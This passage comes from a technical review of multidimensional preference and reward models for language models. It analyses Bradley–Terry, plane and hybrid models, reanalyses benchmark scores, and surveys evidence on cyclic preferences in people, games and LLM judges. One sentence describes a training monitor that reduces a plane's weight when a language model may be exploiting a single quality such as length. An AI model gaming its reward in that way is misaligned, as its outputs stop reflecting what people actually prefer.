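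Zhang and colleagues present the Bradley–Terry model as a special case of their model with one plane, where response i has the coordinates (r_i, 1) or a multiple of them. These vectors have different lengths, so the version with unit vectors contains Bradley–Terry only as a limit. With two planes, the unit-vector version can reproduce any finite set of rewards exactly.

### A dominant response above a cycle

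The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model of Huang and colleagues adds a scalar reward to the plane scores, as multidimensional Elo does, but computes both from text. To justify the reward, they prove a two-part theorem about plane models without one. The first part is that such a model can represent a cycle and a dominant response that beats every member of the cycle if and only if it has at least two planes. This is the four-dimension obstruction we proved for Dynamite.

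According to the second half, more planes do not solve the problem in general. For any fixed number of planes, there is supposed to be some cycle for which no vectors can represent both the cycle and a dominant response. The proof places the members of a cycle at equal angles around a circle, and uses the same arrangement in every plane. With two planes, a new response at (X_1, Y_1) and (X_2, Y_2) has a score of

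(X_1 + X_2) sin θ − (Y_1 + Y_2) cos θ

against the member at angle θ. The sines of equally spaced angles add up to zero, and so do the cosines. The new response's scores against the whole cycle therefore add up to zero, and they cannot all be positive.

This is true, but it only shows that one choice of vectors leaves no room for a dominant response. The two planes hold identical copies of the cycle, so we can move all of it into the first plane by multiplying the distances from the origin there by √2. The log-odds within the cycle stay the same. We can then use the second plane for the dominant response's lead, as we did for Dynamite, without affecting the cycle. This is essentially the construction that Huang and colleagues use in the first half of their theorem, and it works for a cycle of any length. Four dimensions are therefore always enough, which contradicts the second half.

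After training, a model's vectors for existing responses are fixed. If they surround the origin, so that every half of the space contains at least one of them, no new response can beat them all, however good it is. A hybrid model can avoid this by giving the new response a high enough reward. But Huang and colleagues clip rewards to a fixed range, so in their implementation a strong cycle could still outweigh the largest possible reward difference.

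### A version that holds for complete tournaments

A cycle of n responses specifies only the n results in which each member beats the next, so we can choose the winners of all the other pairs in the four-dimensional construction. If we instead specify every result in advance, a corrected version of the claim is true. It states that for any even number of dimensions d, some tournament with a cycle through all its members fits in d dimensions but no longer fits once we add a dominant response.

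To prove this, we start from the lower bound of Rajkumar and colleagues, which guarantees that some tournaments do not fit in d dimensions. Let T be one with as few responses as possible. As we saw earlier, all tournaments in a flip class need the same number of dimensions, and at least one of them has an overall winner. We can therefore flip responses in T until one response, W, beats all the others. Let R be the tournament among those other responses. R has one response fewer than T, so it fits in d dimensions, but adding W, which beats every response in R, gives a tournament that does not.

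We still have to show that R has a cycle through all its members. If it did not, then by a classical theorem we could split it into an upper and a lower tier, with every response in the upper tier beating every response in the lower one. Each tier together with W would have fewer responses than T, so it would fit in d dimensions. By the earlier result on overall winners, each tier without W would then fit in a model with a reward and d/2 − 1 planes. We could use the same planes for both tiers and raise the rewards of the upper tier until it beat the lower one. R would then fit in that model, so R with W on top would fit in d dimensions, which is a contradiction.

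For d = 2, R is the cycle of three responses. For d = 4, R has six or seven responses, because the smallest tournament that does not fit in four dimensions has seven or eight. For d = 8, R has at most 120 responses.

Adding a scalar reward always lets the model represent the dominant response. We keep the vectors for R and give the new response a reward that exceeds every other reward by more than any plane score. Since a reward is equivalent to a plane with coordinates (r_i, 1), this adds two dimensions. Huang and colleagues describe a hybrid with k planes as having dimension 2k + 1, which is the number of values it computes for each response. Their equivalent vector has 2k + 2 entries, one of them a constant, and the rank of the table can reach 2k + 2.

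A plane model with two more coordinates could also represent the dominant response, or any other new response, whatever its log-odds, because adding one row and column to a skew-symmetric matrix raises its rank by at most 2.

A model with two planes can therefore at least approximate anything that the hybrid with one plane represents, even with unit vectors. In the first plane, we put all the responses at the same distance from the origin and at small angles proportional to their rewards, as in the approximation to Bradley–Terry. In the second, we use the hybrid's plane coordinates, shrunk so that the whole vector has length 1. If the hybrid beats a model with two planes in an experiment, it must be because the hybrid learns more easily from limited data and training.

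### Tests on artificial cycles

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their model could learn cycles by building some from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to the same prompt where A beats B on one quality, B beats C on another, and C beats A on a third. Leaving out one of the four qualities at a time gave four datasets of 216 to 363 examples each. They trained Gemma-2B-it, a small Google language model, for 50 passes through each dataset.

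| Qualities in the cycle | Bradley–Terry accuracy | General Preference Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

A ranking can reach 66.7% on a cycle of three, and three of the Bradley–Terry model's four scores are close to that, although Zhang and colleagues describe the model as behaving like a random guess. The perfect scores are expected, since one plane can hold any cycle of three. They show that a network can learn suitable vectors from text, at least for a few hundred examples, when the test and training comparisons come from the same datasets. The results don't measure how often people have cyclic preferences, because the cycles come from judging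 each pair by a different quality.

Huang and colleagues made the task harder by adding a fourth response that beats the other three on the chosen qualities. Each prompt then has six pairs, three within the cycle and three that involve the dominant response. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75%, the expected score for getting the dominant response's three pairs right and guessing the rest. It then rose towards 100% as the models learned the cycle.

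The two-dimensional General Preference Model failed to learn the cycle. This agrees with the theory, which shows that a single plane can represent at most five of the six pairs, or 83%. The hybrids, which add a reward to one or two planes, identified the dominant response sooner than the four-dimensional General Preference Model and reached a higher final accuracy. Four dimensions are enough to represent this pattern, so the slower model's problem was in training. The reward in a hybrid can directly place one response above the rest, while a model with only planes has to learn an arrangement that does so.

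However, the plane part of a hybrid also contributes to the average ranking, alongside the reward, unless its vectors average to zero. Huang and colleagues measured an average of about (0.13, −0.51) in a trained hybrid with one plane. That average has a length of 0.53, out of a possible 1, so the plane contributed to the ranking in that model.

### Benchmark scores by dimension

Both teams also trained models on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs from the Skywork collection and tested them on RewardBench, where the score is based on how often a model prefers the better of two responses. The table shows the average scores for two base models, Gemma-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

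| Preference model | Gemma, Zhang and colleagues | Gemma, Huang and colleagues | Llama, Zhang and colleagues | Llama, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 74.85 | 79.76 | 90.56 | 90.46 |
| Planes, 2 dimensions | 80.33 | 80.99 | 91.37 | 91.14 |
| Planes, 4 dimensions | 80.43 | 80.79 | 91.60 | 91.08 |
| Planes, 6 dimensions | 82.29 | – | 91.86 | – |
| Planes, 8 dimensions | 81.00 | – | 91.90 | – |
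| Reward plus 1 plane | – | 82.20 | – | 91.84 |
| Reward plus 2 planes | – | 81.78 | – | 91.99 |

For Gemma, the first team's two-dimensional model beat Bradley–Terry by 5.5 points. The second team used the same learning rate, batch size and number of training passes, but its gap was only 1.2 points, mostly because its Bradley–Terry model scored 4.9 points higher than the first team's. That difference between baselines is larger than almost any gain in the table. Going from two dimensions to four changed the score by at most 0.23 points, and the score rose for one team and fell for the other.

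Huang and colleagues also used RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark in which the model usually has to choose the best of four responses.

| Preference model | Gemma-2B-it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| Planes, 2 dimensions | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| Planes, 4 dimensions | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| Reward plus 1 plane | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| Reward plus 2 planes | 57.12 | 70.67 |

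The best hybrid leads the best of the other models by 1.23 points on Gemma and 0.85 on Llama. These are single scores without error bars, but we can estimate the sampling error. The percentages imply that the benchmark's six domains have between 102 and 495 items each. If exactly one of the two models is right on one item in eight, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about one point. Huang and colleagues emphasise the hybrid's result in the Ties domain, where some questions have several correct answers. On Llama, the hybrid scored 74.51 in that domain and Bradley–Terry scored 73.53, a difference of one item out of 102.

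Their tests of individual design choices produced differences of a similar size. The highest Llama score, 71.25, came from a hybrid with two planes and no unit-length restriction. Removing the restriction from the hybrid with one plane lowered the score from 70.95 to 69.98. Zhang and colleagues report that the restriction consistently improves models with prompt-dependent weights. Their figures support this for Llama, but the Gemma models without the restriction scored higher at two, four and eight dimensions.

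The hybrids beat every other model that Huang and colleagues trained, on both benchmarks and with both base models. The comparisons share training data and test items, so they are not independent, but together they are mild evidence that a separate reward helps. The results give no consistent sign that preferences need four dimensions rather than two.

Even a large and reliable gain would not be evidence of cycles. Both benchmarks pair a correct or better response with an incorrect or worse one, and a perfect scalar reward could rank every pair correctly. A model with more coordinates may score higher because its extra parameters make training easier or reduce overfitting. To detect cycles, a benchmark would need judgements on all three pairs among three responses to the same prompt.

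### Treating each plane as a separate score

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use the planes to train the language model itself. The language model writes eight responses to each prompt. A fixed General Preference Model compares them and, in each plane, gives each response its average score against the others. The method rescales these averages so that every plane has the same spread, then adds them using the prompt's weight for each plane. Training then makes responses with high totals more likely. A monitor reduces a plane's weight if the variation in scores starts to concentrate in that plane, which may mean that the language model is exploiting a single quality such as length.

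They evaluated the trained model on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares its answers with reference answers to 805 prompts. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 44.2% with one plane to 51.9% with two and 56.5% with three, then was 56.2% with four and 55.7% with six. With three planes, rescaling them together instead of separately lowered the win rate to 52.3%.

The gain from using three planes instead of one is too large to be sampling error, but it does not show that the language model benefits from cyclic preferences. The method averages each response's scores against the rest of the group, which gives the least-squares ranking, up to a constant factor, and discards the cyclic part. The gain must therefore come largely from how the method balances several rankings.

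Umer and colleagues interpret their three planes as roughly separating contrasts such as helpfulness against verbosity. Comparison data do not determine this separation. If two planes have equal weights, we can replace their first coordinates a_1 and a_2 with (a_1 + a_2)/√2 and (a_1 − a_2)/√2, and do the same with the second coordinates. The vectors keep their lengths and the predicted preferences stay the same, but the scores in the individual planes change, and so can the responses that this training method favours.

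## 1969 to 2026: how much cyclic structure real comparisons contain

We need several comparisons among the same items to find out whether preferences contain cycles, so benchmark scores are not enough. Two dimensions are enough to reproduce every majority preference in two thirds of the election and survey tournaments in one collection. Cycles also appear in people's choices between gambles, in some competitive games and in language models' judgments of answers. However, many of these cycles involve near-ties, and a cycle in which each comparison rests on a single vote is weak evidence of a cycle in the underlying preferences.

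### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky tried to produce cycles in the choices of individual people. He used five gambles that each paid either a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
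| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed each gamble's chance of winning as the shaded part of a wheel, without a number. Neighbouring gambles look almost equally likely to win, so a person may choose the one with the larger prize. The difference in chance between A and E is much easier to see, so the same person may choose E over A. If so, the person prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, D to E, and E to A.

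Tversky tested 18 students and kept the eight who showed signs of cyclic preferences. Each then chose between the two gambles in every pair 20 times. Most usually took the larger prize in neighbouring pairs and the better chance of winning in the pair furthest apart. Because Tversky selected them for this tendency, his results don't show how common it is.

The number of dimensions depends on how large a difference in the chance of winning must be before a person takes it into account. Someone who ignores differences of 1/24 and 2/24 prefers A to B and C, B to C and D, C to D and E, D to E and A, and E to A and B. This is the pattern of rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, and it fits in two dimensions. Someone who ignores only differences of 1/24 prefers C to D, D to E and E to C, and prefers all three to A. A cycle whose three members all beat the same option takes four dimensions.

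Tversky looked for cycles in the majority choices of each of eight people and tested whether chance could explain them. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne showed that his test used the wrong probability distribution. With a corrected test, they found a significant violation of transitivity for only one of the eight.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober raised a different objection in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). A person may have a consistent ranking at every moment but change it between questions. That person's majority choices can then form a cycle even though the person never held cyclic preferences. There is a limit to how strong such a cycle can be. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so averaging over rankings gives

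P_AB + P_BC + P_CA ≤ 2.

The reverse cycle has the same limit. With up to five options, any probabilities that satisfy these conditions for every triple can come from a mixture of rankings. Regenwetter and his co-authors reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found many of them consistent with transitive preferences.

Choice frequencies can't always show whether a person's preferences are cyclic. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in 60% of sessions, and has the opposite preferences in the other 40%. Each of those three preferences then has a frequency of 60%, but a mixture of transitive rankings could produce the same frequencies. To tell the two apart, experimenters have to ask for all three choices in every session and check whether they form a cycle. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum has argued for analysing whole patterns of answers in this way.

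### When consistent people form a cycle

The same limit applies to groups. An annotator with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so for a group of such annotators the three probabilities add up to at most 2. The three annotators with rotated rankings described earlier reach this limit, with a two-thirds majority for each preference, so no group of consistent annotators can produce a stronger balanced cycle. In rock-paper-scissors at 80%, the probabilities add up to 2.4. To reach that sum, at least 40% of the annotators would have to hold the whole cycle themselves, each agreeing with all three preferences.

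If three judges each pick a ranking of three responses at random, 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, produce a majority cycle. With very many judges the figure is 8.8%. Real judges usually agree more than random rankings do, which makes cycles rarer.

However, according to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), under mild assumptions the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. But a hundred responses contain 161,700 triples, so one cycle among them may matter very little. The paper also states that a reward model can represent human preferences if and only if they contain no majority cycle. As we have seen, this is true for representing which response the majority prefers in each pair, but not for representing the exact preference probabilities.

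### Tournaments from elections and surveys

The website PrefLib collects data on preferences, from election ballots to opinions about sushi and cars. Rajkumar and colleagues took 114 tournaments from it, each with 5 to 23 items. Of these, 76 were locally transitive and so fit in two dimensions.

Far fewer tournaments would be locally transitive by chance. The flipping argument from 2021 implies that (n − 1)! · 2^(n − 1) of the tournaments on n labelled items are locally transitive, which is 37.5% of all tournaments on five items, 11.7% on six and 0.24% on eight. But rankings are also locally transitive, so the 76 include any tournaments that had no cycles.

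The other 38 tournaments need at least four dimensions, because only locally transitive ones fit in two. For those with at most nine items, Rajkumar and colleagues calculated an upper bound of four or six. Some of these bounds would have held for random results, since any tournament on six items fits in four dimensions and any on eight fits in six, and this weakens the evidence for simple structure. A majority of 51% also counts the same as one of 95% in a tournament, and a few more votes could remove some of the cycles.

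In their companion paper, Veerathu and Rajkumar surveyed 290 PrefLib tournaments to see which were rankings and which of the others fit their model of tiers. Of the six they display, only the sushi tournament is a ranking. They also measured how well a single ranking predicts majorities in held-out comparisons, using several ranking methods on five datasets. The table shows the error of the best method and of a ranking derived from an eight-dimensional blade-chest model.

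| Dataset | Items | Comparisons per possible pair | Best ranking's error | Blade-chest ranking's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, small set | 10 | 2,222 | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Jokes | 100 | 180 | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| Sushi, large set | 100 | 5 | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| Tennis | 742 | 0.09 | 28.1% | 31.1% |
| Dota 2 (video game) | 757 | 0.04 | 21.5% | 22.8% |

When each pair has many votes, a single ranking matches the majority preference on at least 95% of pairs, even for a hundred jokes. We might have expected more majority cycles among jokes, since people's taste in them varies a lot. Errors are larger where pairs have few votes, but there we can't distinguish cycles from sampling error.

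### StarCraft and tennis

A model with a fixed number of planes requires us to guess the rank in advance. Lee and Chen avoid this by limiting the nuclear norm of the log-odds matrix, which is the sum of its singular values, or 2(λ_1 + … + λ_k). They find the matrix that makes the observed results most probable while keeping this sum below C · n, where n is the number of players, and choose C by checking predictions on a validation set. The fitted matrix can have many planes, as long as their λ values are small enough to keep the sum below the limit.

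The limit also makes the fit easier to compute. The average of two matrices that satisfy the limit also satisfies it, so the problem is convex and any locally best solution is the best overall. A limit on the rank doesn't have this property, because the average of two rank-2 matrices can have rank 4.

Suppose a fraction p of all pairs have met. Lee and Chen prove that, with high probability, the mean squared error of the estimated probabilities is at most a constant times

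C / √(pn).

They also prove that no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in general. The product pn is roughly the number of opponents each player has faced. For log-odds of a given typical size, the C that a table requires grows at most with the square root of its rank. A table with four times the rank may therefore need four times as many opponents per player for the same guarantee.

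Lee and Chen tried the method on professional matches in the video game StarCraft II and in men's tennis, and held back 30% of the matches for testing.

| | StarCraft II | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Players in the training data | 1,958 | 723 |
| Pairs that had met | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Chosen C | 2.98 | 0.43 |
| Bradley–Terry accuracy | 71.3% | 65.8% |
| Lee and Chen's accuracy | 76.6% | 65.2% |

The extra flexibility helps in StarCraft and slightly hurts in tennis. Lee and Chen suggest that this is because StarCraft players can choose among many units and strategies that counter one another, while a tennis professional with an obvious weakness does not last long. In each sport, the log-likelihoods they report favour the same model as accuracy does. But these totals are several times larger than coin-toss predictions would give for the number of matches, so accuracy is the safer measure.

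Their most striking figure is that 70% of StarCraft triples violate stochastic transitivity. They count a violation whenever one player is favoured over another but is the easier opponent for a third player. Every cycle is a violation, but so is our earlier table with probabilities of 55%, 55% and 95%, which has a clear ranking, so the 70% isn't the share of triples that are cycles. If we filled in the log-odds at random, a quarter of triples would be cycles and another half would be rankings that break the rule, so 75% would count as violations.

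The 70% is also an estimate from the fitted model. It covers all 1.25 billion triples of players, although in very few of them had all three pairs played each other. The better predictions are good evidence that StarCraft results depart from Bradley–Terry, but we can't tell from the 70% how many cycles there are.

### Language models as judges

Developers often ask a language model to compare two answers because human judgements are slow and expensive. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two OpenAI models as judges on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts. They showed the judge every pair of answers in both orders, twice each, and averaged its probabilities. They compared four sets of three models, and the gap in answer quality varied between sets.

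The result depends heavily on how we treat near-ties. Xu and colleagues call an average between 47.5% and 52.5% a tie. They count a triple as non-transitive if, for example, A beats B and B beats C but A only ties with C. *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts this case. The table shows the share of prompts with a non-transitive triple, with and without the tie rule.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
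|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 21.4% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Weaker two close | 6.0% | 22.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Stronger two close | 4.0% | 22.9% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.4% | 20.9% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, is less transitive. The difference is large when ties are included, but without them each judge has the higher rate of cycles in two of the four rows. They also measured how far each win rate was from the one Bradley–Terry predicts from the other two pairs, where 0 is a perfect match. This score was 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts are therefore closer to fitting a single reward, but it does not clearly produce fewer cycles.

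The instructions given to the judge matter as well. For the three models of similar quality, Xu and colleagues tried six prompts with GPT-4-Turbo.

| Prompt | Non-transitive, with the tie rule | Non-transitive, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose directly | 8.4% | 2.9% |
| Choose directly, with a checklist | 8.0% | 2.9% |
| Reason first | 19.0% | 5.8% |
| Reason first, with a checklist | 22.0% | 6.5% |
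| Reason first, may declare a tie | 17.9% | 11.4% |
| Reason first, with a checklist, may declare a tie | 24.0% | 17.3% |

Asking the judge to reason before choosing made its verdicts less sensitive to the order of the answers but roughly doubled the number of non-transitive cases.

Most of these cases occur where the judge is sensitive to the order of the answers. With the direct prompt, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same three verdicts in both orders for 217 of the 805 prompts. Only one of these had a cycle, compared with 22 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues take the remaining cycles as a sign that the judge's criteria can work like rock-paper-scissors when answers are close in quality, but one prompt is little evidence for that.

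Xu and colleagues compared 20 models using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The cycles disappeared when they averaged over prompts to get overall win rates. But when they used one randomly chosen verdict for each prompt and pair of models, a cycle appeared among Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, Yi-34B-Chat and Claude 3 Opus.

Other studies that count cycles directly find low rates. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models judge the coherence of eight summaries for each of 30 documents. The share of triples that formed a cycle ranged from 0.8% for Llama-3.1-70B to 4.1% for Mistral-Small-3.1, compared with the 25% expected if coin tosses decided each comparison. But between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle, and Gupta and Kumar see this as inconsistency that the low averages hide.

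Eight summaries make 56 triples, however, so independent cycles at a rate of 0.8% would leave 36% of documents with at least one cycle, about what Gupta and Kumar found for Llama. A single mistake can also create several cycles. Reversing the result between two items that are k places apart in a ranking creates k − 1 of them. Some documents had many more cycles than this could explain. In one, 17 of Mistral's 56 triples formed cycles, and the maximum possible is 20.

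On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found transitivity violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, so newer models do not always produce fewer cycles. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) cites work that links smaller models and complex or subjective tasks to more intransitivity.

### Cycles as errors

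Many developers treat cycles as mistakes in the data. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-Max to compare responses, removed the verdicts that caused cycles, and trained a smaller judge on the remaining 80%. They found that 68% of responses belonged to at least one cycle under Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts, counting a tie as a preference in both directions. We can't compare this figure with the rates per triple above, because a single tie between the top and bottom of a ranking puts every response in a cycle.

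The filtering reduced this share in the smaller judge from 64.3% to 50.5%, but the judge's agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, a small gain for a test with about 2,500 human labels. Gupta and Kumar also tried removing cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible. Agreement with the human ranking of the eight summary systems improved for one judge, fell for another and stayed the same for two, and each change involved only one pair of systems. If cycles were a good sign of poor judgement, removing them should have helped more.

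*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a similar filter for training data. The filter corrects or downweights comparisons in a cycle if they contradict a reward model that the developers have checked against human-verified examples. But every scalar reward contradicts at least one comparison in any cycle, so the filter would also remove cyclic preferences that people really hold.

There is good evidence that many cycles are errors or near-ties. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) notes that cycles and sensitivity to order are concentrated in pairs of similar quality. Single votes can also form cycles when the underlying preferences have none.

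### Cycles as trade-offs

Others think some cycles reflect what people value. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says these cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. For example, annotators might choose the friendlier of two answers when both seem about equally accurate, but the more accurate answer when one is clearly more accurate. Tversky designed his gambles to elicit this rule.

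An annotator who follows this rule may give the same cyclic answers every time, so more votes won't remove the cycle. Whether a reward should preserve the cycle depends on why annotators choose as they do. If they choose the friendlier answer because they miss a small factual error, the cycle is stable but partly the result of a mistake. If they notice the error and think friendliness matters more, the cycle reflects a real trade-off.

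A third possibility is that cycles come from a mixture of consistent rankings, in language models as well as people. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model may draw on different orderings when we ask it the same questions repeatedly. Pooling the answers then produces cycles even though each ordering has none. Recovering the separate orderings may then be more useful than giving each response more coordinates.

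Published measurements of cycles in people's judgments of language-model answers seem scarce. Most preference datasets have only one pair of responses per prompt, so they cannot contain a cycle. Huang and colleagues trained on artificial cycles. Tang and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena votes, which come from people, and planes hardly improved on Bradley–Terry there. But those votes compare models across many prompts, so cycles within a prompt could cancel out.

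### What repeated votes can show

We can distinguish the explanations by collecting many votes on all three pairs. The table shows how often the observed majorities form a cycle in three cases. In a ranking, each response beats the one just below it 60% of the time, and the top response beats the bottom one 69% of the time, as Bradley–Terry predicts. In a three-way tie, each response wins half the time against either of the others. In a true cycle, each response beats the next 60% of the time, and the last beats the first at the same rate.

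| True preferences | 1 vote per pair | 25 votes per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 22% | 4% |
| Three-way tie | 25% | 25% |
| Cycle | 28% | 61% |

With one vote per pair, the three cases look almost the same. With 25 votes per pair, a cycle rarely appears if the responses have a true ranking and usually appears if they form a true cycle. An exact tie produces a cycle 25% of the time however many votes we collect, but the direction of the cycle is random. In a second batch of votes, a given cycle would appear again 61% of the time if it were real and 12.5% of the time if the responses were tied. A mixture of rankings with a majority cycle would also reproduce that cycle, so to rule out a mixture we would need all three answers from the same judge on the same occasion.

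A model that produces fewer cycles does not always give more repeatable rankings. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to prioritise homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama produced the fewest cycles, but Qwen's final rankings changed least from one run to the next. The share of cyclic triples also stayed roughly constant as they added cases, whereas it fell in their Bradley–Terry simulations. The constant share alone does not rule out Bradley–Terry noise, because if new cases come from the same population as the old ones, three randomly chosen cases are as likely to form a cycle in a large set as in a small one.

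We can also estimate how many votes it takes to distinguish an extra plane from noise. Suppose n responses lie evenly around a circle with log-odds c · sin(t_j − t_i), and each pair gets m votes. This plane has λ = cn/2. Sampling error in each log-odds is about 2/√m, and by a standard result on large random matrices, these errors alone produce planes with λ up to about 4√(n/m). The cycle's λ exceeds this only if mn, which is roughly the number of comparisons per response, is greater than 64/c². That is about 390 comparisons per response if the strongest preferences are 60%, and about 33 if they are 80%. A neural network may need fewer, because it can learn from similar responses to other prompts.
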